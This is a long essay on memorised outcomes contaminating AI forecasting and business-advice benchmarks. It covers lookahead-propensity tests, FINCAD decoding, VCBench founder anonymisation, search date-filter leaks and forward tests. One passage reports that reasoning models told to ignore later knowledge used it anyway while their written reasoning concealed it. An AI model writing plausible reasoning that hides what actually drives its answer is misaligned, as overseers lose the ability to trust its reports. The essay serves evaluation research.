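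Checking whether a model already knows the outcome costs little. *MemTrial* (2026), a study of AI systems that manage investments, gave its models only a date and asked for the returns that followed. It tested 129 dates, with three attempts at each. This check and one other cost $3.87 in total.

The answers can also serve as a baseline. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) builds a currency portfolio entirely from what a model remembers and compares the model's forecasts against it. A tester of business advice could give the model only the company's name and the date, count each success it recalls as an endorsement of the plan, and score those endorsements. If the AI adviser reads the whole plan and scores no higher than this baseline, its score is not evidence that it can judge plans.

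### The lookahead-propensity test

A model may remember a result without using it in its verdict. Gao and colleagues designed a test for whether the memory affects the forecast. It has five steps:

1. Collect the model's forecasts in the usual way, for example by showing it a headline and asking whether the news is good, bad or neutral for the share price.
2. In a separate query, give only the company and the date of the result. Ask whether the price went up or down, and tell the model to answer "unknown" if it doesn't recall.
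3. Read off the probability the model gives to each of the three answers before it prints one, and calculate its lookahead propensity: P(up) + P(down). A value near 1 means that the model commits to an answer, and a value near 0 means that it doesn't.
4. Check that the recalled direction matches what happened when the propensity is high.
5. Test whether the forecasts are more informative when the propensity is high, using the regression below, and repeat the test on results from after the model's training.

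result = β₁ × forecast + β₂ × propensity + β₃ × (forecast × propensity) + error

A positive β₃ means that the forecasts predict results better where the model remembers more, which is the sign of contamination.

Gao and colleagues applied this to 91,357 Bloomberg headlines about 1,587 companies from 2012 to 2023. When the model's forecast was one step better, such as good instead of neutral, the next day's return was 0.21 percentage points higher on average. This difference was 0.14 points when the propensity was 0 and 0.30 when it was 1. Raising the propensity by one standard deviation strengthened the forecast's effect by 32% of its average. In a second test, which predicted companies' capital spending from transcripts of their calls with investors, the corresponding increase was 12%.

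The propensity fell almost to zero for dates after December 2023, when the model's training data end, which is strong evidence that it measures memory. The evidence that memory improved the forecasts is weaker. β₃ was no longer significant in 2024, but the propensity was near zero everywhere, so the test could hardly have detected an effect. It therefore can't rule out that headlines are a better guide to the share prices of heavily covered companies, which are also the ones a model has memorized best. Memory was not the model's only source of accuracy, since its forecasts had a larger effect in 2024 (0.44 points) than before.

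For business plans, the recall question could be "Was the company still trading after three years?", with yes, no and unknown as the answers. A tester with only a few hundred plans could skip the regression, split the plans into the best-remembered and least-remembered halves, and compare recall minus the false positive rate for each half. In the invented test, this difference would be 1 for the recognised plans and 0 for the rest. If a provider doesn't reveal the probabilities, the tester can ask the question many times and count the answers, as Jia did. A low propensity doesn't rule out influence from later writing about similar ideas, because the question concerns only one company.

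### Comparing scores before and after the cutoff

A model's training data is supposed to contain nothing written after a date called the training cutoff. The standard check for contamination is whether the model does better on results from before that date than on later ones.

Comparing a model's scores before and after its cutoff is misleading. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs, so none could have remembered an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions. Models know more about the world as it was near their cutoffs, and this legitimate knowledge gradually goes out of date. Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't prove that a test is free of remembered answers either, because the later questions may have been easier.

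A sudden drop in accuracy exactly at the cutoff is better evidence that the model remembered results, since that memory stops there while general knowledge fades slowly. But the tester has to know where the cutoff is, and Jia found that models' usable knowledge stopped as much as eight months before the date their makers gave. A café also rarely fails in a single day. If it closed in June after months of bad reviews, a model whose training data ended in April may already have a good idea of the result.

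### Telling the model to forget

Many testers tell the model to use only what people knew before a certain date. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works. They gave nine models 477 yes/no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and told them to use nothing from after the start of 2023. Of these questions, 201 resolved before every model's cutoff and 276 after every cutoff. If the models could obey the instruction, they would do no better on the older questions than on the newer ones.

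The instruction closed 48% of the gap in Brier scores. Also asking the models to reason step by step made little difference.

Three of the nine were reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Their remaining gap was larger, at 0.086 against 0.064 for the other six, and 0.097 against 0.067 when Li and colleagues asked all of them to reason step by step. Yet 98.8% of the reasoning models' written reasoning contained no reference to later events, slightly more than the 98.2% for the others, so a tester who read it would have found almost nothing wrong. Li and colleagues suggest that training rewards these models both for following instructions and for being right, so they learn to write an acceptable argument for an answer they already have. But there were only three such models, and they may have remembered more to begin with.

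The newer questions might just have been harder. To check, Li and colleagues compared two models on questions from the last three months of 2024, which came after GPT-5.1's cutoff but before DeepSeek-V3.2's.

| Brier score (lower is better) | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from late 2024 | 0.204 | 0.136 |
| Questions after both cutoffs | 0.21 | 0.23 |

Both models answered the same questions, so difficulty can't explain DeepSeek's large lead on those from late 2024, especially as it did slightly worse on questions too recent for either model's training data. Human forecasters also found the two main groups of questions about equally hard, scoring 0.232 on the older ones and 0.243 on the newer ones. DeepSeek's training data may have included the answers themselves, or only other news from that autumn that made them easy to guess. Either would spoil a backtest, because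 the adviser shouldn't have any information from after the plan's date.

The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues think that knowledge of heavily reported events, such as elections, is harder to suppress. The business result is encouraging, but it comes from perhaps 80 questions, if the six subject areas were about equal in size. Those questions also concerned business metrics, not whether a new venture would survive. A famous startup's success is heavily reported too, so knowledge of it may also be harder to suppress. The instruction may be enough for obscure companies, though a model is least likely to remember those anyway.

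Other wordings have the same weakness. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) found that such instructions have potential but also limits. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reports that a prompt based on recall reduces leakage but cannot guarantee that the model has actually forgotten.

### Suppressing the memory as the model answers

Some researchers intervene while the model is generating its answer. Before a model prints each word, it gives every possible next word a score, and changing those scores changes the answer. FINCAD, a method presented by Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, runs the model on two prompts at once. One contains the financial data that an investor would have had on the day. The other leaves out the data and encourages the model to recall what happened. FINCAD then subtracts the second set of scores from the first:

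adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with the data − α × score from memory

Suppose the model scores "buy" at 2 and "hold" at 1 when it has the data, which makes "buy" 73% likely if these are the only choices. From memory alone, it scores them 1.5 and 0. With α at 1, the adjusted scores are 2.5 and 2, and the chance of "buy" falls to 62%.

FINCAD sets α separately for each company and date. It first measures the model's confidence about the direction of a company's shares on 12 past dates. If the model is equally confident on all of them, its confidence probably just reflects a general bias in the company's favor. If its confidence varies a lot, it may have memorized particular events, and FINCAD then subtracts more on dates when the model's confidence is unusually high.

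Li, Wang and Ma tested FINCAD in simulated share trading from 2010 to 2020. With FINCAD, one model, Qwen2.5-14B, ended with portfolios 45% smaller on average than without it across five very large companies, but only 1% smaller for one small company. In 2025, after the model's cutoff, FINCAD changed its results for the five large companies by less than 2% on average, as expected if it were removing memories. However, results rose by 10% for the small company and fell by 10% for a medium-sized one, although the model had no memory of that year to remove.

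The smaller profits from 2010 to 2020 don't prove that FINCAD was removing memories either. The uncorrected model made $1.09 million and the corrected one $237,000. But holding shares in the chipmaker NVIDIA would have turned $100,000 into $1.38 million, so any change that kept the model out of a rising share would have had a similar effect. Li, Wang and Ma acknowledge they can't say exactly how much of a change in profit comes from memory.

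They also checked whether FINCAD made old data a better guide to which models would do well in 2025. Across 11 models, FINCAD raised the correlation between the rankings on old data and on 2025 data from 0.779 to 0.846. Hiding the company names instead lowered it to 0.547, and a stronger instruction to ignore the future lowered it to 0.482. However, FINCAD's advantage disappeared when they left out Qwen2.5-14B.

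Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, steer a large model with two small ones, one trained on what the large model should forget and the other on what it should keep. This significantly reduced the large model's recall of company mergers, with almost no loss on a test of general knowledge. In their other financial test, on airline shares, they removed outdated information from 2014 to 2016, so it doesn't show that the method can remove knowledge of the future. The method can also fail when the small models were trained on a different answer format.

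Another approach is to rebuild the answer from dated evidence. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* describes a system that checks the date of every claim in a model's reasoning, searches again when a claim fails, and writes the final answer only from claims that pass. Compared with ordinary date-limited search, this cut the influence of later information on one model from 13.1% to 1.8%, while accuracy fell only from 85.4% to 83.9%. But the model that writes the final answer still has what it learned in training, and Li and colleagues' results show that later information can affect a verdict even when none appears in the reasoning.

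These methods have a drawback in a test for over-endorsement. If an adviser tends to say yes to everything, it will probably also say yes when it sees only the company's name. Subtracting that answer would remove part of the tendency that the tester wants to measure. FINCAD's check for steady confidence should limit this, but nobody appears to have tested it on business advice. FINCAD also needs access to the model's internal scores, and Li, Wang and Ma tried it only on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading chatbots. *TEMPO* (2026) trains the model to answer as of a given date, so the adviser being tested is different from the one people use.

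### Should testers abandon these backtests?

Li and colleagues recommend against testing models on events from before their training cutoffs. Zhang and Stadie disagree, writing that backtests "need not be discarded; they need one defensible reference". They propose estimating how much memory has inflated a score and subtracting that amount. The estimate can come from the drop in scores at a known cutoff or from comparison with a similar model that hasn't seen the results.

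Gao and colleagues are closer to the sceptics than they first appear. They don't want researchers to discard AI forecasts, but if their test detects contamination, they advise using only results from after the cutoff.

The corrections are still rough. In the experiment with two copies of a model, the drop at the cutoff suggested inflation of 0.052, about twice the true average of 0.024. Among commercial models, Zhang and Stadie found a clear drop of 0.078 for GPT-5.5. They found no significant inflation in five others after adjustment, but their method could have missed inflation smaller than about 0.05 to 0.10.

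Correction is even harder for old business plans. For a café that opened in 2015 and closed in 2018, the comparison model would have to come from before 2018, and language models of that age were far too weak to give business advice. Zhang and Stadie show that a weak comparison model can make results look contaminated. The drop at a modern model's cutoff doesn't help either, because it measures how well the model remembers recent results, not events people have been writing about for years. For plans this old, the sceptics have the better case, and a good score should count for little unless the model also scores well on the plans it remembers least.

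A bad score is more informative than a good one. Memory usually moves a verdict towards the true result, so an adviser that endorses many failed plans despite having read about some of them would probably endorse a larger share of failed plans it had never seen. The invented adviser's false positive rate was 45% on the whole test and 90% on the plans it didn't recognise. The main exception is a company that the press praised for years before it collapsed, since the model may have read more praise than news of the failure.

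## Disguising the plans: the founder benchmark VCBench

A tester can try to keep a model from recalling a result by hiding whose it is. *VCBench*, which researchers at the University of Oxford and Vela Research released in September 2025, does this for 9,000 startup founders. Most of them started American companies between 2010 and 2018, and each company had raised between $100,000 and $4 million. The model reads a founder's disguised profile and predicts whether the company succeeded.

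In VCBench, a founder succeeds if, within eight years, their company is sold or goes public at more than $500 million, or raises more than $500 million in funding. Only 810 of the founders (9%) did. Someone who sold a company for $400 million counts as a failure, and so does the owner of a profitable business that never needed much outside money.

The profiles contain founders' career histories but not their business plans. One example lists the new company's industry, a history degree from the university ranked 42nd in the world, six to nine years as chief executive of a small software company, and the sale of an earlier company for $15 million to $50 million. It doesn't mention the new company's product, customers or prices. The benchmark can therefore measure how well a model picks founders, but it provides only indirect evidence about whether a model approves too many plans.

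### From a CV to an anonymous profile

The researchers took their data from LinkedIn and Crunchbase and kept only what each founder had done before starting the company in question. An early draft of *VCBench* describes the rest of the process:

1. They filled gaps by checking one source against the other.
2. A language model standardised the wording and flagged internships and short courses for removal. This step reduced 2,155 different names for degrees to 404.
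3. They deleted the names of people and companies, along with places and dates. The language model also looked for names hidden in job titles, such as "Software Engineer (Microsoft India)".
4. They replaced each university with its world ranking, and the dates of each job with a range of years. They also merged 314 industries into 61 groups, each with at least ten founders.
5. They asked language models to name the founders, adjusted the profiles and tried again. They then dropped many of the founders whom the models had named, starting with those named at least twice.

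Job titles were the hardest part to disguise. After this work, the 41,183 job records still contained 16,374 different titles, and an unusual title or sequence of jobs can identify someone. The researchers concede in the draft that they could hardly make every profile identical to several others without removing far more detail.

They tested the disguise on 300 successful founders. Gemini-2.5-Pro tried to identify them with web search, and DeepSeek-R1 tried without it.

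| What the profile showed | Named with web search | Named without |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except the founder's name | 77.0% | 17.2% |
| No names, places or dates | 18.3% | 1.2% |
| The same, plus university ranking in bands | 15.4% | 2.3% |
| The same, plus exact university ranking | 12.7% | not reported |
| Final version | 15.1% | 1.3% |

Giving the exact ranking of a founder's university made the founder harder to identify than giving no ranking. The benchmark uses rankings from the 2000s, but the model sometimes looked up the latest list and settled on the wrong university. This protection was luck, since a model that found the right list could narrow the university down to one.

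The researchers ran this test only on successful founders, because the best-known founders tend to be successful. If they are right, any remaining recognition will mostly lead a model to endorse founders who did succeed.

For a model without web search, 1.3% amounts to about ten of the 810 successes. That would hardly matter for GPT-4o, which endorsed about 131 of them, but it could matter more for GPT-5, which endorsed only 35. Newer models may also recognise more founders than DeepSeek-R1 did. In a separate check of 300 founders, OpenAI's o3 identified 4.3%. The researchers found no sign of identification in the models' reasoning about those founders. This is weak reassurance, because Li and colleagues found that later knowledge can affect an answer without appearing in the reasoning.

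### Lost memory or lost information?

GPT-4o and o3 also judged the founders from profiles that hid little more than the name. Both did much better.

| | Precision, name hidden | Precision, full disguise | Recall, name hidden | Recall, full disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.8% | 29.1% | 20.0% | 16.2% |
| o3 | 51.7% | 42.4% | 20.6% | 7.0% |

The disguise may have lowered the scores by stopping the models from remembering founders, as intended, or by removing facts that a good judge would legitimately use. Because the drop is so large, the benchmark's creators suspect that memory accounts for more of it than the missing facts do. Their figures support this explanation better for o3 than for GPT-4o.

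Out of every 1,000 founders, GPT-4o endorsed about 18 successes and 21 failures when it could see employers and universities. With the full disguise it endorsed 15 successes and 36 failures, so most of the lost precision came from endorsing more failures. For memory to explain this, GPT-4o would have had to remember roughly four in ten of the failures that it endorsed under the full disguise. That seems too many, given that DeepSeek-R1 could name only 17% of the successful founders from the same profiles, and failed founders are probably harder to recognise. Lost information is a likelier explanation, because the disguise removed what distinguished a celebrated startup from an obscure consultancy when both became a "company with 51–200 employees".

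o3 endorsed 19 successful founders per 1,000 before the profiles were disguised and 6 afterwards. The difference of 13 is about 14% of all successful founders, slightly less than the share that DeepSeek-R1 could name. Memory of the founders could therefore explain the whole drop, but so could the information lost in disguising the profiles.

A tester could separate the two causes by restoring the information without revealing identities, for example by replacing "Google" with "one of the 100 largest technology companies". VCBench's creators propose adding company prestige in this way. If precision recovered while identification stayed rare, lost information would be the main cause.

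### Nine models and the F0.5 score

Newer models have replaced all nine that the benchmark's creators tested, so the scores are mainly useful for showing how the measures behave. The share endorsed and the last column can be calculated from precision, recall and the 9% success rate.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Share endorsed | F0.5 | Recall minus false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
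| GPT-4o | 29.1% | 16.2% | 5.0% | 25.1% | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37.6% | 8.4% | 2.0% | 22.1% | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 29.5% | 10.1% | 3.1% | 21.2% | 0.08 |
| o3 | 42.4% | 7.0% | 1.5% | 20.9% | 0.06 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 17.2% | 59.0% | 31% | 20.1% | 0.31 |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 16.9% | 48.6% | 26% | 19.4% | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 53.7% | 4.3% | 0.7% | 16.2% | 0.04 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 12.6% | 69.1% | 49% | 15.1% | 0.22 |
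| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.1% | 3.0% | 0.5% | 11.8% | 0.03 |

The models differed widely in how many founders they predicted would succeed, even though they were given the same profiles. Gemini-2.5-Flash predicted success for about half of the 9,000 founders, more than five times the share that succeeded, while GPT-5 predicted it for only about 64.

The creators rank models by F0.5, which combines precision and recall but gives more weight to precision:

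F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall ÷ (0.25 × precision + recall)

In counts, this equals

F0.5 = 1.25 × successes endorsed ÷ (founders endorsed + 0.25 × all successes)

An adviser that rejects every founder scores zero, while one that endorses every founder scores 11% because its recall is perfect. DeepSeek-V3 scored less than one percentage point above the adviser that endorses everyone, although it was right about more than half of the about 42 founders it endorsed.

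F0.5, like other summary scores, assumes a certain ratio of potential gain to potential loss. The second formula implies that endorsing one more founder raises the score on average if that founder's chance of success is above the current score divided by 1.25. For GPT-4o this threshold is 20%, which suits someone who could gain four times what they could lose. Recall minus the false positive rate has a threshold equal to the base rate, here 9%, which suits someone who could gain about ten times what they could lose.

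This is why GPT-4o comes first on one measure and Gemini-2.5-Pro on the other. Gemini's advice would be worth more than GPT-4o's if the gain from a success were more than about 5.7 times the loss from a failure, and less otherwise.

GPT-4o's lead on F0.5 is also fragile. VCBench scored each model on six groups of 1,500 founders, and o3's score ranged from 13% to 30%. In the early draft, o3 came first and GPT-4o fourth. DeepSeek-V3 endorsed almost 3% of founders in the draft, about six times its later share. The draft's profiles still included the number of LinkedIn connections. Removing that one detail may have made DeepSeek-V3 endorse fewer founders, although other changes to the data could also be responsible.

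### From a 9% success rate to the real one

VCBench includes more successes than a random sample would, because rare successes make scores unstable. Its creators estimate that 1.9% of comparable founders succeed in reality. At that rate, 10,000 founders would include 190 successes and 9,810 failures. If GPT-4o kept its recall of 16.2% and its false positive rate of 3.9%, it would predict success for about 31 of the successes and 383 of the failures. Its precision would fall from 29% to about 7%.

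At the real success rate, Gemini-2.5-Pro's advice would be more useful than GPT-4o's only if a success gained about 29 times what a failure lost, compared with 5.7 times at the benchmark's rate.

The same conversion matters for the finding that most of the models did better than professional investors. Y Combinator, an American accelerator, picked successes at 1.7 times the real-world rate, and a group of leading venture capital firms did so at 2.9 times. GPT-4o's precision was 3.2 times the benchmark's success rate. To put the investors on the benchmark's scale, its creators multiplied their precision by the ratio of the benchmark's success rate to the real-world rate. But precision doesn't rise in proportion to the success rate. By this method, an investor who was right 30% of the time in reality would get an impossible precision of 142%.

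If recall and the false positive rate stay the same, the odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) among endorsed founders change in proportion to the odds among all founders. Lowering the overall success rate from 9% to 1.9% therefore divides the odds among endorsed founders by about 5.1. *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) gives investor figures for the benchmark that roughly fit this method.

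| | Precision if 9% succeed | Precision if 1.9% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 13% | 2.7% |
| Y Combinator | 14% | 3.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 17% | 3.9% |
| Leading venture capital firms | 23% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4o | 29% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5 | 54% | 19% |

GPT-4o's lead over the top firms is larger under the correct conversion than under simple multiplication, which would have given the firms 26% on the benchmark. But the correct conversion assumes that the benchmark's founders are typical successes and failures. LinkedIn and Crunchbase cover visible technology founders best, and the researchers removed some successes because models could identify them.

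The comparison with investors also has problems that no conversion can fix. GPT-4o could endorse any founder in the collection, while an investor sees only some deals and has to compete for them. In *What Makes a Venture Capitalist Successful?*, Jackson and Strebulaev (2026) report that 5% of American venture capitalists make 90% of the industry's profits, and their Midas List comparison suggested that being well known brings better deals. The investors' precision therefore reflects their reputation and any help they gave their companies, as well as their judgment.

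The models also had the advantage of hindsight. The profiles give each company's industry, and a model trained in the 2020s was trained on text about which industries had produced giant companies. An investor in 2012 didn't know which ones would do so over the next eight years. But the investors could meet the founders and study their products.

Precision alone also favours whoever endorses the fewest founders. GPT-5's 54% is based on about 64 endorsed founders, and a firm with a large fund might need to back more.

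The benchmark's creators have a commercial interest in the result. Product Hunt's *Leading quant VC* presents Vela Partners, the firm connected with Vela Research, as a venture capital firm that uses AI. This is a reason to want someone else to measure investors' results, preferably on the same profiles, though it doesn't make the scores wrong.

### Simple rules and newer entries

The creators published half of the profiles and kept the other half for scoring new entries. Qu reported in September 2026 that a system called Verifiable-RL led the leaderboard with an F0.5 of 36.6%. Its developers trained it by rewarding correct predictions. GPT-4o was still the best general-purpose model, at 25.7%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its rank probably reflects which models people have entered.

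*When Career Data Runs Out* (Ihlamur, 2026) lists two other systems, Policy Induction at 34.0% and Random Rule Forest at 28.1%. People who helped create the benchmark also helped develop these two systems and Verifiable-RL.

Ihlamur tested a single rule, which was to endorse anyone who had already sold a company or taken one public. On 900 of the public profiles, the rule scored 28.9%, better than GPT-4o's average. Those profiles seem to have been unusually favourable to the rule, because Ihlamur's counts for the other 3,600 imply a score of only about 17%. Over all 4,500, the rule would score about 20%, roughly level with Gemini-2.5-Pro and ahead of GPT-5. This comparison is approximate because the models' averages cover all 9,000 founders. Still, any adviser that costs more than this rule should have to outscore it.

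The rule misses most successes because 84% of the successful founders in the 900 profiles had no earlier sale or listing. Ihlamur found little to distinguish these founders from those who failed. A larger model with 28 facts about each founder scored 28.1% on the unpublished half. It picked 224 founders, of whom 73 succeeded.

*Predicting Founder Success Without an LLM* (May 2026) used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. With 42 facts about each founder, it reached an F0.5 of 24.6%, almost the same as GPT-4o, in under two minutes on a laptop. It predicted success for about 8% of the founders, and its recall minus its false positive rate was 0.17, better than GPT-4o's 0.12. The forest was trained on thousands of labelled examples and GPT-4o was not, so the comparison partly reflects that training.

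The paper also describes the forest as roughly 13 times better than the average venture capital fund. That figure appears to come from dividing the forest's precision of 25.1%, measured in a sample where 9% of founders succeed, by the real-world success rate of 1.9%. If only 1.9% of founders in the sample succeeded, the forest's precision would be about 6%, or three times the average.

Mahesh and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-5.2, to write screening rules as computer code, which then sorted the founders without further use of the model. The final version had a precision of 37.5% and an F0.5 of 25.0%. The method makes each verdict easy to trace, but the score may be too high because the researchers chose the rules using the results of all 4,500 public founders, including those on whom they then tested the combined system.

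*PHBench*, the related benchmark of product launches, shows how much such choices can matter. Its best system, built from the top three of 144 attempts, had an F0.5 of 28.4% on the data used for choosing but 9.7% on unpublished results.

PHBench also took disguise further than the founder benchmark. Three Gemini models received only 11 facts about each launch, such as its category and a rounded number of votes, and nothing about what the product did. They were also given the share of launches that led to a Series A, which was 0.78%. All three ranked the launches less well than a simple statistical formula on average precision, a measure that rewards putting successes near the top of the list. The test had only 53 successes, so the differences are uncertain. The models' average estimates of a launch's chance of success ranged from 0.5% to 1.3%, close to the true rate. The models did not endorse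 large numbers of launches under these conditions, but heavily disguised cases with a stated base rate are very unlike a founder's request for advice.

Ihlamur argues that career data have reached their limit and that better predictions would need information about the idea, the market and the team. Verifiable-RL's higher score suggests that the profiles contained more information than Ihlamur's methods could extract. Still, a benchmark of advice needs to include the idea, and ideas are harder to disguise than careers. A tester can replace a university with its ranking and keep much of what mattered about it. But Airbnb's plan stays recognisable until the tester removes the air mattresses and the strangers' homes, and an adviser needs those details to judge the plan.

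## Plans whose results the model cannot have seen

A tester can leave a plan intact, rather than disguise it, if its result was never in the model's training text. To ensure this, the tester can use plans that ended after the training cutoff, use a model trained only on older text, or run a forward test.

### Plans that ended after the cutoff

Suppose a model's stated cutoff is the end of 2024, and a tester picks cafés that closed in spring 2025. If the real cutoff is later than the stated one, the model may have seen reports of the closures. Paleka and colleagues note that developers publish cutoffs to tell users when answers may be out of date, not to guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. One version of GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023 and said it had no information about later events. When told that its cutoff was November 2023, it described a meeting between Presidents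 Biden and Xi on 15 November, which was first announced on 8 November. Paleka and colleagues concede that the model may have guessed.

Researchers don't even agree on models' stated cutoff dates. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) gives the cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as late 2024, while *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) gives it as December 2025. This didn't affect either study's results, because both asked only about events in 2026. But a tester who trusted the earlier date could include cafés that closed in 2025, and the model might have read about those closures. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the cutoff or, more safely, using only results from after the model's release.

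Even then, a chatbot's hidden instructions can add later facts. The instructions for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. That would be a useful hint about how a 2024 plan to import furniture from China turned out.

The plan also has to begin after the cutoff. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a test of AI forecasters, excludes questions about events already under way at a model's cutoff, because such questions can make recent models look better than they are. Suppose a café opened in January 2023, and the model has to predict whether it survived three years. The result came in January 2026, after GPT-5.5's cutoff by either account. But a model that had seen the café's listing in November 2025 could predict survival and almost always be right. Even if 15% of such cafés closed each year, only about 3%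 would close in the two months between the listing and the result.

For slow plans, this rule removes most of the time a backtest was supposed to save. In December 2026, a tester who wants three-year results needs a model with a cutoff before December 2023. GPT-4o's stated cutoff is just early enough, but a tester who goes by its release date would have to wait until August 2027.

The method suits plans that finish quickly. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) predicts whether announced company mergers will go through, using only models with cutoffs before its test period began in January 2025. It reports significantly better forecasts than those implied by market prices. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) gives models the plans that researchers registered for their experiments and compares the models' forecasts with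 results released after their cutoffs.

### Search results from the future

When an adviser can search the web, many testers limit its searches to pages from before the plan's date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested Google's date filter on 393 forecasting questions in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, collecting about 100 pages for each question. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained strong evidence from after the cutoff date, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer outright. DuckDuckGo's filter did worse, at 81% and 55%.

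Some of these pages had changed since publication or carried the wrong date. The researchers also found two less obvious leaks. In a search about a café, an old review might be unchanged but have a sidebar linking to news of the café's closure, or a recently updated guide to every café in town might leave it out.

El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect by giving a model different sets of pages for 93 questions from 2025, after its training cutoff. Its Brier score improved from 0.242 with pages that had no later information to 0.108 with pages that contained strong later evidence. The first score is hardly better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. They had chosen questions for which some page revealed the answer, so the average benefit across all questions would be smaller. The problem is probably worse for old plans, since about 46% of the pages for questions from 2021 contained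 later information, compared with 27% for 2025.

Today's search engines also rank old pages by what matters now. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, and the city's virology institute featured prominently, although it became famous only with the pandemic. A search for home-rental startups limited to 2009 might put Airbnb at the top and omit its forgotten rivals. Removing pages that contain later facts wouldn't correct the ranking.

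Extra filtering reduces leaks in the pages themselves. After *OracleProto* (2026) applied its filter, only 137 of 10,000 sampled search results still stated a later fact. If these leaks were spread evenly, an adviser that read 50 results per plan would still see at least one for about half the plans.

Saving search results before the outcome exists is better than searching afterwards with date filters. Tao, Li and Fan (2026) did this in *ForecastGym* for 150 questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Every two days they recorded what four search services returned. When they repeated the searches after the outcomes were known, with date filters on, the results came close to stating the outcome for up to 92% of the questions. The saved results also let them test several models on identical evidence. Changing the search service altered a model's Brier score by up to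 0.043, more than the difference between the best and worst models. So a tester comparing two advisers on business plans should give both the same saved results.

### Plans that finished early

The choice of plans can reveal the answer even when the text doesn't. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking a forecaster, as if it were 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A forecaster who knows that the test takes place in 2025 can work out that the answer is no, because the tester already has the answer and a yes could not be known until 2026, when she would have turned 100.

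Keeping only recent plans whose results are known can skew a test. Suppose a tester in December 2026 collects café plans from 2025 and keeps those for which "still trading after three years" has a known answer. All of those cafés have failed, because a café can't be known to have lasted three years until three years have passed. An adviser that always says no would get a perfect score. If success instead means raising a large funding round within 18 months of launch, the only known results among companies launched six months ago are successes, so an adviser that endorses every plan would get a perfect score.

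Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set and at least 10% in another. Testers can avoid it by including a plan only if they could have confirmed either result by now, so the full three years or 18 months must have passed.

Questions written after the results are known can also give those results away. One set that researchers generated from news articles included a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular street in Detroit. Nobody would ask that unless it had happened. Simple classifiers with no skill at forecasting correctly answered more than 80% of the yes/no questions in one such set. A tester who reconstructs a café's plan from a report of its closure may likewise write "the owner expects the old boiler to last another winter", a detail that matters only because the boiler failed.

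### Models trained only on old text

A tester could safely show café plans from 2015 to a model trained only on text written before that year, because the results could not have been in its training data. Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, trained a series of such models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. The largest has 4 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes another yearly series and a check that the cutoffs hold. Each model's predictions get steadily worse the longer after its final year a text was written.

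Kelly and colleagues argue that avoiding later text reduces a model's ability very little, but they compare their models only with other small ones. Their largest model averaged 58% on tests of common sense and reading, against 69% for Google's Gemma-3-4B, an ordinary model of about the same size. It averaged 31% on a test of simple instructions, such as keeping to a length limit. It can read only about 1,500 words (2,048 tokens) at a time, while the business plans in the Nigerian competition averaged 13,000 words.

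The largest model with an early cutoff is probably talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained it on text from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They taught it to chat using old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias (talkie-lm, *talkie 13b*). They also trained a second model with the same design on modern text, so researchers can see how much difference the training text makes.

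A strict cutoff is hard to enforce even with old books. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) notes that the model talkie correctly identified who was president in 1936. Another model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, produced the words "Digitized by Google".

None of these models is good enough to stand in for the chatbot that the cook consulted. A more capable one wouldn't be an adequate substitute either, because over-endorsement probably depends a lot on how a company trains its chatbot to talk to users. A tester who found that a 2014 model endorsed too many cafés would learn little about Claude or ChatGPT.

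Date-limited models are more useful for finding out how much anyone could have predicted. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) presents its models' accuracy as a conservative lower bound on how much could have been predicted. If a weak model with a 2014 cutoff ranks the 2015 cafés better than chance, the plans must contain some information about the cafés' prospects, because the model can't be remembering the results.

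### Thirty live Kickstarter projects

A forward test avoids all these problems because the results don't exist yet when the model makes its predictions. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) is the best example so far. It asked AI models and people to predict which projects on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding website, would raise the most money.

The researchers chose 30 American technology projects with goals of at least $10,000, all launched after the models' cutoffs and all still raising money. GPT-5 turned each project's page into a summary of about 500 words, leaving out the product's name, the website and the amount raised so far. The researchers collected all the predictions between 31 October and 2 November 2025 and posted them to a public archive before the final results were known.

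Each of 19 models compared all 30 projects in pairs, in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons per model. For each comparison, the model wrote a short analysis and then named the project it expected to raise more. The researchers ranked the projects by the number of comparisons each project won.

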